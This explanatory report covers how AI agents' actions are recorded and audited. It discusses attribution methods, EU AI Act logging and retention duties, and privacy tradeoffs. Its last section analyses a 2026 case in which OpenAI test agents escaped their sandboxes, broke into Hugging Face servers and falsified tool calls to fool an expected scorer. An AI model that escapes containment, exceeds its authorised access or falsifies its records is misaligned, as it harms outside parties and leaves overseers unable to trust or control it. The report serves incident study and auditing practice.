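The agent with the highest average is the likely author of that passage. A lasting change in its lead over the others suggests a handover. The researchers used windows of 64 tokens, or about 50 words, so the method may miss very short contributions.

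The accuracy figures come from two different tests, so the two sets of scores are not comparable. The first test was to identify which agent had written each token of an intact text. The second was to identify which agent had caused the failure in failed runs from Who&When.

| Question | Evidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote each token? | Intact final text, without logs | 82% to 87% |
| Which agent caused the failure? | Complete transcript | 33% to 54% |
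| Which agent caused the failure? | Transcript without agent names, with tracing | 22% to 24% |
| Which agent caused the failure? | Transcript without agent names or tracing | 0% to 4% |

After the researchers removed the names, tracing achieved roughly half to two-thirds of the method's accuracy on complete transcripts. The result is still weak evidence against any particular agent. A random guess among four agents would be right 25% of the time. The evidence is weak partly because the small Llama model that did the judging made many mistakes even with complete transcripts.

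Ordinary editing weakens the signal further. Translating the text into Chinese and back lowered the share of correctly assigned tokens by more than five percentage points, and so did replacing a tenth of the passages with unmarked text. The researchers supplied the starting point of each passage, so the losses could be larger in practice. They did not test deliberate removal or forgery of the signal. The method also works only if every agent applies it while writing. In the hotel case, all three companies would have had to agree to that before the booking.

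## Legal duties, retention and access to records

Most operators can decide what an agent's log contains and how long they keep it. In the European Union, the AI Act will limit that choice for systems it classifies as high-risk, but its logging rules do not apply yet. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the July 2026 amendment that postponed these rules until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and until 2 August 2028 for the products covered by Annex I. Guidance written before the amendment may still give the old date, 2 August 2026.

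### When an agent counts as high-risk

Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* points out that the Act does not mention AI agents by name, so an agent's classification depends on what it does. An agent that scores people's credit applications, filters job applications or triages emergency calls falls under Annex III. The lending agent whose borrower stopped paying after 14 months would probably be high-risk. The agents that email customers or pay suppliers would not be, unless the firm also gave them a task such as screening job applicants.

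A system with a use listed in Annex III can avoid the high-risk classification if it does not materially influence decisions. Help Net Security considers this exemption hard to claim for an agent that calls tools and acts on the results. This view is convincing for an agent that rejects applicants, but less so for one that only converts their CVs into a common format.

Under Annex I, which concerns product safety, an agent can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs an outside safety assessment. The amendment excludes systems used only for purposes such as convenience or efficiency, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. It also moves machinery to a part of the annex where the Act's logging rule does not apply directly, so an agent that controls a factory machine would come under the machinery rules instead.

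Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. If a firm launches a lending agent in November 2027 and replaces its model the following spring, people may disagree about whether the new model is a significant change. The firm would need dated version records to argue its case.

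### What providers and deployers must do

The Act assigns duties to two main parties. The provider develops a system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. Under the definitions in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, someone who uses an agent for a personal, non-professional activity is not a deployer.

The rule on record-keeping is short. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime. The logs have to cover events that are relevant to three purposes:

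- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, such as an unplanned change to its intended purpose;
- helping the provider monitor the system once it is on the market;
- helping the deployer monitor its operation.

The Act lists minimum fields only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Such systems must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. It has no such list for a lending agent. Zhao and colleagues add that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular claim.

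The provider's instructions for use must also describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs, according to the European Commission's *Article 13*. If an agent's log records the caller's identity only in a list of tags, the instructions should explain the tags.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change this period. Financial institutions keep the logs with the documentation that financial law already requires. Article 19 sets the same six-month minimum for providers. Deployers and providers only have to keep logs that are under their control.

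Keeping logs for six months would have been enough for the Medicare portal, where 84 days reportedly passed between the access and the notice to the government, but it would be too short for a loan that fails after 14 months. The retention period must suit the system's purpose, which is a reason to keep lending logs longer.

The words "under their control" matter because an agent's records are often spread across several companies. If an agent runs on its provider's servers, the deployer may have only a dashboard, and the provider must keep the underlying log. A company that supplies one of the agent's tools may have neither the provider's nor the deployer's duty to keep logs. But the amended Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs, and the provider can use that agreement to secure the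 tool's records. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt from this requirement.

Help Net Security reports a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small mid-cap companies, a category just above small and medium-sized firms, the amendment caps fines at the lower of the two.

### The three records compared with the law

The table compares these duties with the parts of lifecycle documentation.

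| Record | What the Act requires for a high-risk system | What it does not specify |
|---|---|---|
| Goal record | Intended purpose, planned changes and oversight measures, in the instructions for use | The user's instruction, the limits on a single run, each grant |
| Activity log | Automatic recording of events relevant to the three purposes | Which events and fields, such as tool arguments, retries and stated reasons |
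| Outcome record | Monitoring by the deployer and reports of serious incidents | Checks of the final state, late results, corrections |
| Protection | Storage for at least six months | Hash chains, signatures, second writers |

A record may be necessary for the Act's purposes even if the Act does not name it. For example, if a filter stops a lending agent from opening an applicant's medical file, the log should include the blocked attempt because it helps to identify a risk.

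*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough to satisfy Article 12 when people and AI systems share high-risk work, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. On that reading, the law would also require records of approvals and handovers. The wording of Article 12 does not settle the question. However, deployers must assign oversight to competent people, and without approval records a deployer would find it hard to show that those people carried it out.

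Article 12 does not require tamper-proof logs either. Help Net Security argues that a log has no value as evidence if someone could alter it unnoticed, and recommends signing each action with a key that the agent does not hold. The piece's author is building a product that does this. An unsigned log can still be useful as evidence, because a bank's records can confirm an entry about a payment. Signing alone would not be enough to comply, since a signed log that leaves out every refusal would still fail the Act's first purpose.

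The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) describes regulators and standards bodies as converging on logs that are automatic, tamper-evident and detailed enough to reconstruct a chain of decisions. Article 12 of the EU AI Act explicitly requires only that logging be automatic. The Consensus also cites a Chinese framework that asks operators of large-model services to log system and user activity, and Chinese security advice that calls for complete operational logs for the open-source assistant OpenClaw.

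### Laws, standards and drafts

Several documents could fill in the details that the Act leaves open, but they differ in authority.

| Document | Type | Scope | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12 of the AI Act | Law | Logging by high-risk systems | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Draft European standard | Logging and human oversight | Unfinished in April 2026 |
| ISO/IEC DIS 24970 | Draft international standard | Logging by AI systems | Unfinished in April 2026 |
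| NIST AI 300-1 | Draft US guidance | Documentation of datasets and models | Initial public draft in September 2026 |
| draft-ietf-wimse-aims-00 | IETF working-group draft | Agent identity and authorization | Work in progress in September 2026 |

A law binds everyone within its scope, but a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it compulsory. However, following an official European standard can create a legal presumption that a system meets the requirements the standard covers. A draft standard can change, so a vendor that claims to follow one should name the exact version.

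None of the drafts replaces an operator's own decisions about what to record. The NIST draft leaves the documentation of whole systems "to future work". Under the IETF draft, which is more relevant to agents, audit records "MUST be tamper-evident". Zhao and colleagues explain that such a "MUST" applies to software that implements the draft and creates no legal duty. The draft also leaves the policy rules and compliance criteria to each deployment. Kuehlewind and Birkholz's proposed auditing architecture is another Internet-Draft, and its current version expires on 19 November 2026.

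Spain's AI supervisory agency has issued a guide to logging as part of a series on the Act, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The European Commission must also publish guidelines on the high-risk requirements, including Article 12. By 2 September 2027, it must provide a template for the plans that providers use to monitor their systems on the market. The Annex III duties begin three months later, so a provider that waits for the template may have little time to change its log format.

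### Developers, deployers and orchestrators

The Singapore Consensus has no legal force, but its division of responsibilities suits agents better than the Act's two main roles. Bengio and colleagues expect developers to log how an agent broke down its goal, which plans it rejected and how the information it retrieved influenced its decisions. They also expect developers to let users inspect what the agent did for them. OpenAI had earlier proposed giving users a list of an agent's actions so that they could check its work without approving every step.

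Deployers should use alerts based on the log's contents to respond to incidents. Whoever runs the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates several agents, has to keep the agents' records consistent across companies. The AI Act's logging rules do not give this operator a separate role.

That division works if somebody runs such a layer. Nobody did for the hotel booking that passed through three companies, so the companies would have to decide by contract who combines their records when a guest complains.

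### Keeping evidence while holding less personal data

A detailed log is useful to auditors and also to anyone who steals it. Kuehlewind and Birkholz note that audit records reveal a user's intentions and the data the agent handled, and often contain personal or confidential information.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to hold only the personal data they need for a stated purpose, and only for as long as they need it. The amended AI Act does not affect the GDPR. An operator therefore can't justify keeping every customer record an agent read just because an auditor might want it.

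Suppose a bank's lending agent rejects an applicant, who then asks the bank to erase all data about her. The AI Act requires the bank to keep its logs but allows data-protection law to override that duty. The GDPR gives people a right to erasure but makes exceptions, including for data that the law requires an organisation to keep. Because each law makes an exception for the other, whether the bank can keep a piece of data depends on whether that data is necessary. The bank has a good case for keeping the decision, the model version and the figures the agent used. It has a weaker case for keeping a medical letter that the agent opened by mistake, because Article 12 does not require the full contents of every file. It could delete the letter and keep a log entry showing that the agent opened it.

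Article 12 does not require logging for agents outside the high-risk category. If a customer asks the operator of the email agent to erase her data, the operator therefore needs another reason to keep it, such as defending itself against a legal claim.

Trade secrets cause a similar conflict. A log may contain a vendor's system prompt or a customer's prices, and each company will want to keep its own information from the other's auditor. An auditor who receives the log without the system prompt can still check who approved an email, but not whether the agent followed its standing instructions.

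Model providers also delete records on their own schedules, and some keep nothing for certain customers. This protects privacy, but it removes a second party's record like the one Hearsay used to check its ledger. An operator that chooses a provider without retention should store the model's inputs and outputs itself or accept that nobody can check them later.

### What an auditor can still check

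Operators can hide, delete or lock away sensitive content and still keep useful evidence. The methods preserve different things.

| Method | What an auditor can still check | What the auditor loses |
|---|---|---|
| Hashing: keep a hash and delete the text | Whether a copy from elsewhere is identical to the original | The contents, if nobody else has a copy |
| Redaction: remove names and other details | Order of events, approvals, versions | Rules that depend on the removed details |
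| Tiered retention: delete details in stages | Everything at first, then less | Details that nobody needed until after their deletion |
| Sealed access: encrypt the log for a named auditor | Everything the log recorded | Nothing, unless someone loses the key |

Hashing is useful for checking whether files are the same. If the operator keeps only the hash of an attachment, an auditor can compare it with the hash in the grant and with the hash of the recipient's copy. Kuehlewind and Birkholz want operators to be able to register just the hash of a conversation with an outside log and store the text elsewhere under their own controls. They warn that registering the hash still reveals that an interaction took place and when.

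Hashing doesn't hide short pieces of data well. An eight-digit account number has only 100 million possible values, and an ordinary computer can hash them all within minutes and find the match. Including a secret key in the calculation prevents this. The operator has to use the same key for the log and the grant, or the same account number will produce different hashes and the auditor can't match them.

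**Redaction** can break a log's tamper protection. If each link in a hash chain covers the full text of an entry, removing a name breaks the link, and the auditor can't distinguish lawful erasure from tampering. The operator can avoid this by hashing each field separately with its own random value and building the chain from those hashes. The operator can then delete the name and its random value, and the rest of the entry will still verify. The operator has to choose this format before the agent runs.

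What the operator redacts also determines which rules an auditor can still check. If the operator replaces every recipient with the same label, nobody can check whether an address was on the customer list. The operator could preserve that check by giving each recipient a different label and adding a field that records whether the address was on the list, but the auditor would then depend on the software that filled in the field.

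**Tiered retention** is the most practical method for large logs. The following schedule is invented for the customer-email agent.

| Age of the run | What the operator still has | What an auditor can check about a leaked email |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 90 days | The full log | What the email said, who approved it and what the agent had read |
| 90 days to one year | Recipients, times, approvals and hashes | Who approved it, and whether the recipient's copy is genuine |
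| One to three years | Grants and hashes | Whether a grant covered that file |

The full log would still be available if someone complained on day 84, but not on day 100. The operator should therefore stop deleting a run's records as soon as someone questions the run. This schedule would not suit a high-risk lending agent, because deleting parts of its automatic log after 90 days could breach the six-month minimum. For loans, the bank could also set the deletion date based on when the loan is repaid rather than when the run took place.

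**Sealed access** preserves the most evidence. An auditor with the key can even apply rules that require judgement, such as one that depends on whether an email identifies "the only dairy farmer on the island". Kuehlewind and Birkholz recommend support for such encryption when a record must include the data a tool returned. However, a sealed log contains just as much personal data, and erasure requests still apply to it. The operator could encrypt each customer's data with a separate key and destroy that key on request. The operator also needs a readable version, perhaps redacted, to investigate everyday faults.

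Shared identifiers also raise a privacy problem. The booking number that lets an auditor join three companies' logs also lets each company learn more about the traveller's activity. Kuehlewind and Birkholz suggest giving each service a different identifier, or replacing the chain of names when a request leaves a company with a meaningless code that only that company can translate. If the travel agency deletes its translation table after a month, an auditor can no longer connect the hotel's record to the traveller's request.

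### Who may read the records

A record is of little use to people who have no right to see it. The routes to access below apply in the EU, and some apply only to high-risk systems.

| Reader | Route to the records | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Its own systems and the provider's instructions | Logs on another company's servers |
| Customer or user | A contract, or a view built into the agent | Often only the customer's own runs |
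| Outside auditor | A contract, or appointment by a regulator | The scope of the contract or appointment |
| Regulator | Requests, orders and inspections | Records that no longer exist |
| Injured party | A data-protection request, a complaint or a court order | Trade secrets and other people's data |

The responsible regulator depends on who built the agent. The EU's AI Office supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, such as an agent that OpenAI builds on its own model. National authorities supervise most others, including a bank's lending agent.

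The amendment allows the AI Office to order access to the systems of companies it supervises, enter their business premises, copy their records and appoint independent auditors. A company may decline a simple request for information, but anything it supplies must be correct. If the AI Office makes a formal decision instead, it can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover until the company complies. It can also order a company to retain data, but this does not help if the company has already deleted it.

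An outside auditor hired by the operator has none of these powers. The operator decides which logs the auditor sees, so the contract should list the records to be provided, including those written by other systems, such as the mail gateway.

An injured person is in the weakest position to obtain records. Deployers of Annex III systems must tell people when they use such a system to make, or help make, decisions about them. A rejected loan applicant would therefore learn that an AI system was involved. She could request her own data, complain to a regulator or ask an equality body for help. That body can obtain documents through the market surveillance authority, which can request them from the bank. The customer whose details leaked through the email agent would receive no such notice, because that agent is not high-risk.

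The AI Office generally has five years from an infringement to impose penalties, but a deployer may be free to delete its logs after six months. A regulator could therefore open a case in the fourth year about a run whose logs no longer exist. An operator that might need to defend itself in such a case has a reason to keep at least the grants, hashes and delivery records for longer, as far as data-protection law allows.

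## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 as a test of agent records

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The investigators had plenty of records, and OpenAI, Hugging Face and an outside team have published accounts of what they found.

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could attack software: GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells, and an internal research model trained to be highly persistent. The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a target program with a specified vulnerability, and the agent proves it succeeded by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI ran the agents in separate sandboxes and meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. From 8 July, the agents exchanged messages through a shared store of software packages and got online. They then found Hugging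 Face credentials exposed on the web, and between 11 and 13 July they ran their own commands on Hugging Face's production servers.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. The board's raw data has about 1.2 million entries because the agents split each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces. The report's text gives about 63,000 non-file messages, while its table of categories adds up to about 70,700. With roughly 6,000 files and some unclassified entries, either figure fits the published total.

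### Three accounts of the same attack

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, when it knew that an autonomous agent had attacked it but did not know whose agent it was. The company had used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Commercial models refused the work because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company used GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own servers.

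Hugging Face published a longer account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters, according to the account's summary as quoted in Bruce Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). It reconstructed the actions from logs on an outside sandbox that the agents had taken over, and matched them with its own platform logs. The count starts at 02:28 UTC on 9 July, two days before an agent first extracted files from a Hugging Face server, so it probably includes preparation as well as the attack.

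OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and the outside investigation both appeared on 26 August. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke with nine of its researchers.

| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
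|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Recovered agent logs and its own platform logs | Evaluation and training runs, security alerts, files the agents had stored elsewhere | Message board data and about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning |
| How they read them | Matched the agents' commands with platform events | Reviewed millions of runs and traced the intrusion with outside advisers | Had AI agents search the data, then checked samples by hand |
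| AI tools | GLM-5.2 | Its own models, to search for vulnerabilities | GPT-5.6 Sol, with about $400,000 of free credits |
| Missing or withheld | The agents' reasoning, and any actions it could not recover | The name of one affected company | Parts of many transcripts, and details of how OpenAI trained and used the research model |
| Out of scope | Events inside OpenAI | A separate review of how OpenAI handles alignment incidents | Earlier incidents in training, safeguards, OpenAI's response |

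### What the assigned task settled

The goal record makes it easy to judge whether the agents complied. According to Wijk and colleagues, each agent was told to use only the specified vulnerability and warned that it would fail if it took another route. Breaking into Hugging Face was therefore a violation, whatever the agents hoped to gain. Their written reasoning shows that they knew the attack was out of scope.

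Many of the agents that looked for another route had tasks that nobody could complete as instructed, because the specified vulnerability did not give access to the flag. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks have this problem. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and that these accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. If the goal record had marked these tasks as never solved, staff could have watched those runs more closely.

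The agents were also wrong about how OpenAI would score them. They had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the flag. Within hours, they worked out how to calculate the flags without attacking their targets, but they believed that using this shortcut would disqualify them. They spent days trying to fool the scorer they expected. As Wijk's team understands it, OpenAI ran no such check, and any agent could have passed by submitting its calculated flag. The transcripts show only what the agents believed about the scoring, so an auditor needs to get the actual rule from the operator.

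Permissions were broader than the task required. Many workloads shared one credential for the package store. OpenAI reports that in May, agents in an earlier training run built a message board using only that credential, without exploiting any vulnerability. The rule about the specified vulnerability did not by itself forbid agents from contacting each other, so using a message board would not have broken it.

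Agents on the July board also gave each other work. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. No person had authorised these assignments, so they did not amend any agent's goal record. The agents may still have treated them as instructions, because OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool.

### Conduct and motive in the transcripts

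No harness had connected these agents, so no parent identifiers linked them. Wijk's team had to reconstruct the links by tracing which agents wrote and read each message. The agents had chosen their own names, which made this harder. Until their third visit, the team thought "PHASEONE" was a phase of a joint project, but it was part of an agent's name. An identifier assigned by the harness would have prevented this mistake.

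The transcripts recorded when each run began and ended but gave no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct those times within the available time and computing budget, so the investigators estimated them. The estimates are good enough to show how the attack grew over several days, but they would be weak evidence in a dispute about which of two actions a minute apart came first.

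To check for missing activity, the investigators took 100 messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The margin of error for a sample of that size is about six percentage points either way. The board was a second record of the same actions, but the agents could interfere with it. They sometimes tried to edit or delete messages, though the investigators saw no such attempt succeed. By the end of the period, the agents also had administrator access to the package store.

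The accounts differ on the agents' motive. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI's report also describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal them. Wijk's team concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, because many were already convinced that their tasks had no legitimate solution. Either motive would explain why the agents downloaded private test data.

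Hugging Face could see only the agents' actions, while Wijk's team could read their reasoning. Written reasoning can leave out what drove a decision, but here some of the agents' behaviour is consistent with it. The agent that had handed out hundreds of assignments asked others to look for a connection between Hugging Face's servers and the test targets. When they found none, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. This supports the investigators' interpretation for one important agent. However, OpenAI had access to the same kind of evidence and described the motive differently, so the motive remains unsettled.

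The investigators' dependence on AI also limits their findings. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, and the team could check only part of this output. GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, which could make the agents' conduct look more excusable or better coordinated than it was. The same model had powered about 5% of the attacking agents. Wijk's team did not catch it lying but could not rule out that it had lied.

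### Falsified transcripts

The agents had a reason to falsify their transcripts because they expected a scorer to read them. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%, contain falsified tool calls, where the transcript shows a different command from the one the agent ran. In one test, the recorded output was a word that the recorded command could not have produced. At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts.

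All the falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious tests. The true share could be higher, since a careful falsification would be harder to notice. The investigators also looked for subtler cases and for signs that agents had erased earlier entries. They found neither, but could not rule them out.

The broad account of the attack draws on hundreds of transcripts, the message board and Hugging Face's own findings, so a few false entries would not overturn it. Conclusions about a single agent are less secure. If an agent's own transcript is the only evidence that it ran a harmless command, an auditor can't be sure that it did. However, the preparations for a falsification were visible in the transcript, so an auditor could identify the point after which its entries needed outside confirmation. As in the Hearsay experiment, a hash chain would not have exposed the false entries.

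Wijk's team found altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI had given the team, but OpenAI's report states that none of the attempts the company observed to manipulate records of tool use affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements can be true if the graders and monitors use a different log from the one in those transcripts. Comparing the two logs would then show how many calls the agents had falsified. The team did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside the agreed scope.

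In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' deception was aimed at the automated scorer, not people, which is reassuring about their intentions. It would still have misled a human auditor reading the same transcript.

### What only Hugging Face's records could show

OpenAI could tell from its agents' runs what the agents had requested and received. It reported that they executed code on 41 production workers, which are servers that process datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's records were needed to establish what the agents had left unchanged. On 16 July, Hugging Face said it had found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets and had verified that its published software packages were clean. It was still assessing whether the agents had reached customer data.

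By 27 July, it had found that the agents had accessed the contents of five customer datasets, which seemed to be connected with ExploitGym or a related test called CyberGym. The only customer records they had read were operational data about search queries. An outcome record closed on 16 July would have left open which customer data the agents had accessed.

Hugging Face's records also showed who was responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted the company as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI's own data. Three days later, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored elsewhere. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) highlights that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI's report says that two of them had already been revoked.

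Hugging Face's investigation also found two other matching details: the address of OpenAI's package store and an account that the agents had used on another company's platform. The address alone might have meant that an outsider had misused OpenAI's server. Together with the credentials and the shared account, it was strong evidence that both companies were investigating the same attack.

### Alerts that did not stop the runs

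Some of the failures were in recording. The transcripts lacked timestamps, many had gaps, and the shared credential made it harder to tell agents apart. OpenAI told Wijk's team that it had erased the earlier message board when it switched to a new package store on 6 July, but its own report says that it preserved the old store's storage, so copies of the older messages may survive there.

Reading the records in time was a separate problem. Several warnings came before the Hugging Face attack, whereas no alarm seems to have prompted OpenAI's discovery in the case of Australia's Medicare portal.

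| Date | What OpenAI's staff or systems noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent using a message board and unauthorised internet access | Agents continued to use the package store to communicate |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to ExploitGym agents using a message board | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the run |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of the package store | OpenAI took the store offline and restarted cyber evaluations on 7 July |
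| 19 July | An alert reported unusual activity connected with the store | OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face the next day |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. The June case was a failure to act, because responders read the evidence and understood that agents were using a message board. But OpenAI says the importance of this was not apparent in early July to the leaders responsible for incident response. It concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response. An operator therefore needs a rule for who must be told about such a finding and who can stop a run.

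Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on 13 July, a week before OpenAI learned of its own part in it. The last action in Hugging Face's reconstruction came about 57 hours after an agent first extracted files from the company's servers. The attack had spread over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

OpenAI did not use its auto-review system, in which a second model checks risky tool calls, during these evaluations, but later tested it on some of the runs. In these preliminary experiments, the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested, which suggests that the runs contained enough evidence for earlier detection. The result does not show how many harmless actions the system would also have flagged, which matters with tens of thousands of agents.

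These staff decisions also matter in judging responsibility. Schneier asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against unauthorised access to computers, and compares the attack to the Morris worm, an earlier experiment that escaped from a lab. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone told the agents to attack Hugging Face. An inquiry into OpenAI's fault would depend more on records of who knew what on 27 June and who approved the restart on 7 July than on the transcripts.

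### Access to the causes

Investigators also had limited access. Hugging Face never saw the agents' reasoning. Wijk's team could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems directly or run the research model that had powered about 95% of the attacking agents. The private version of the report contains over 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, and the authors paraphrased others.

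In an earlier post, METR had described what an independent investigation of agents' tendencies could cover. This investigation left out three of those topics, and each would have required further access:

| Question left out | Access it would need |
|---|---|
| Did the behaviour belong to a wider pattern? | Records of other evaluations, training runs and incidents |
| Would the agents have done something worse in other circumstances? | The ability to run the same model in new tests |
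| How did the behaviour arise in training, and how could OpenAI correct it? | Training tasks, rewards and earlier versions of the model |

OpenAI addressed the last question itself and found that training had sometimes rewarded the research model for probing systems outside its task, and that this behaviour became more common during one training run. The explanation is plausible and not flattering to OpenAI, but Wijk's team did not check it, and OpenAI redacted part of what the team's report said about the model's training.

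Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI asked the outside team to examine a narrow period, which the article gives as 7 to 13 July. The formal period began on 26 June, but almost all the data came from 7 July or later, so Fortune's dates are close to the period covered in practice. The review period left out the first message boards in May and the agents' attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July. OpenAI also chose the dates and could redact any information that was not already public.

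The arrangement has some merit. OpenAI invited the team back twice, and the set of transcripts grew from about 285 to about 1,300. The authors state that, apart from the redactions they mention, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They consider the exercise an excellent precedent.

They also acknowledge that, while drafting, they knew a harsh report might discourage other developers from admitting outside researchers, and that this influenced some of their decisions about wording and redactions. They stand by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right to the records, rather than an invitation, would face less of this pressure.

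### From a test to ordinary deployments

The incident cannot be used to estimate how often agents in ordinary use break into other companies' systems or falsify their logs. OpenAI had switched off safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, launched tens of thousands of agents and let some run for days on tasks they could not complete. It later found that its production software and standing instructions could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this test. Although that figure comes from OpenAI's own preliminary experiments, it is reason enough not to apply the 7% to a company's email agent.

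The investigators were also in an unusual position. OpenAI developed the models and had their raw reasoning, which a company that buys access to a model may never see. Few operators could spend $400,000 on analysis after an incident, but few would need to, since a person could read most runs of an email agent in an afternoon.

Even this one case shows that an operator cannot assume an agent's transcript is accurate just because the agent has no permission to edit it. The agents in this test falsified entries because they thought a scorer would read them. Some operators do use a language model to grade their agents' transcripts, and an agent that learns of this has the same incentive to falsify entries. Those operators especially need a second writer.
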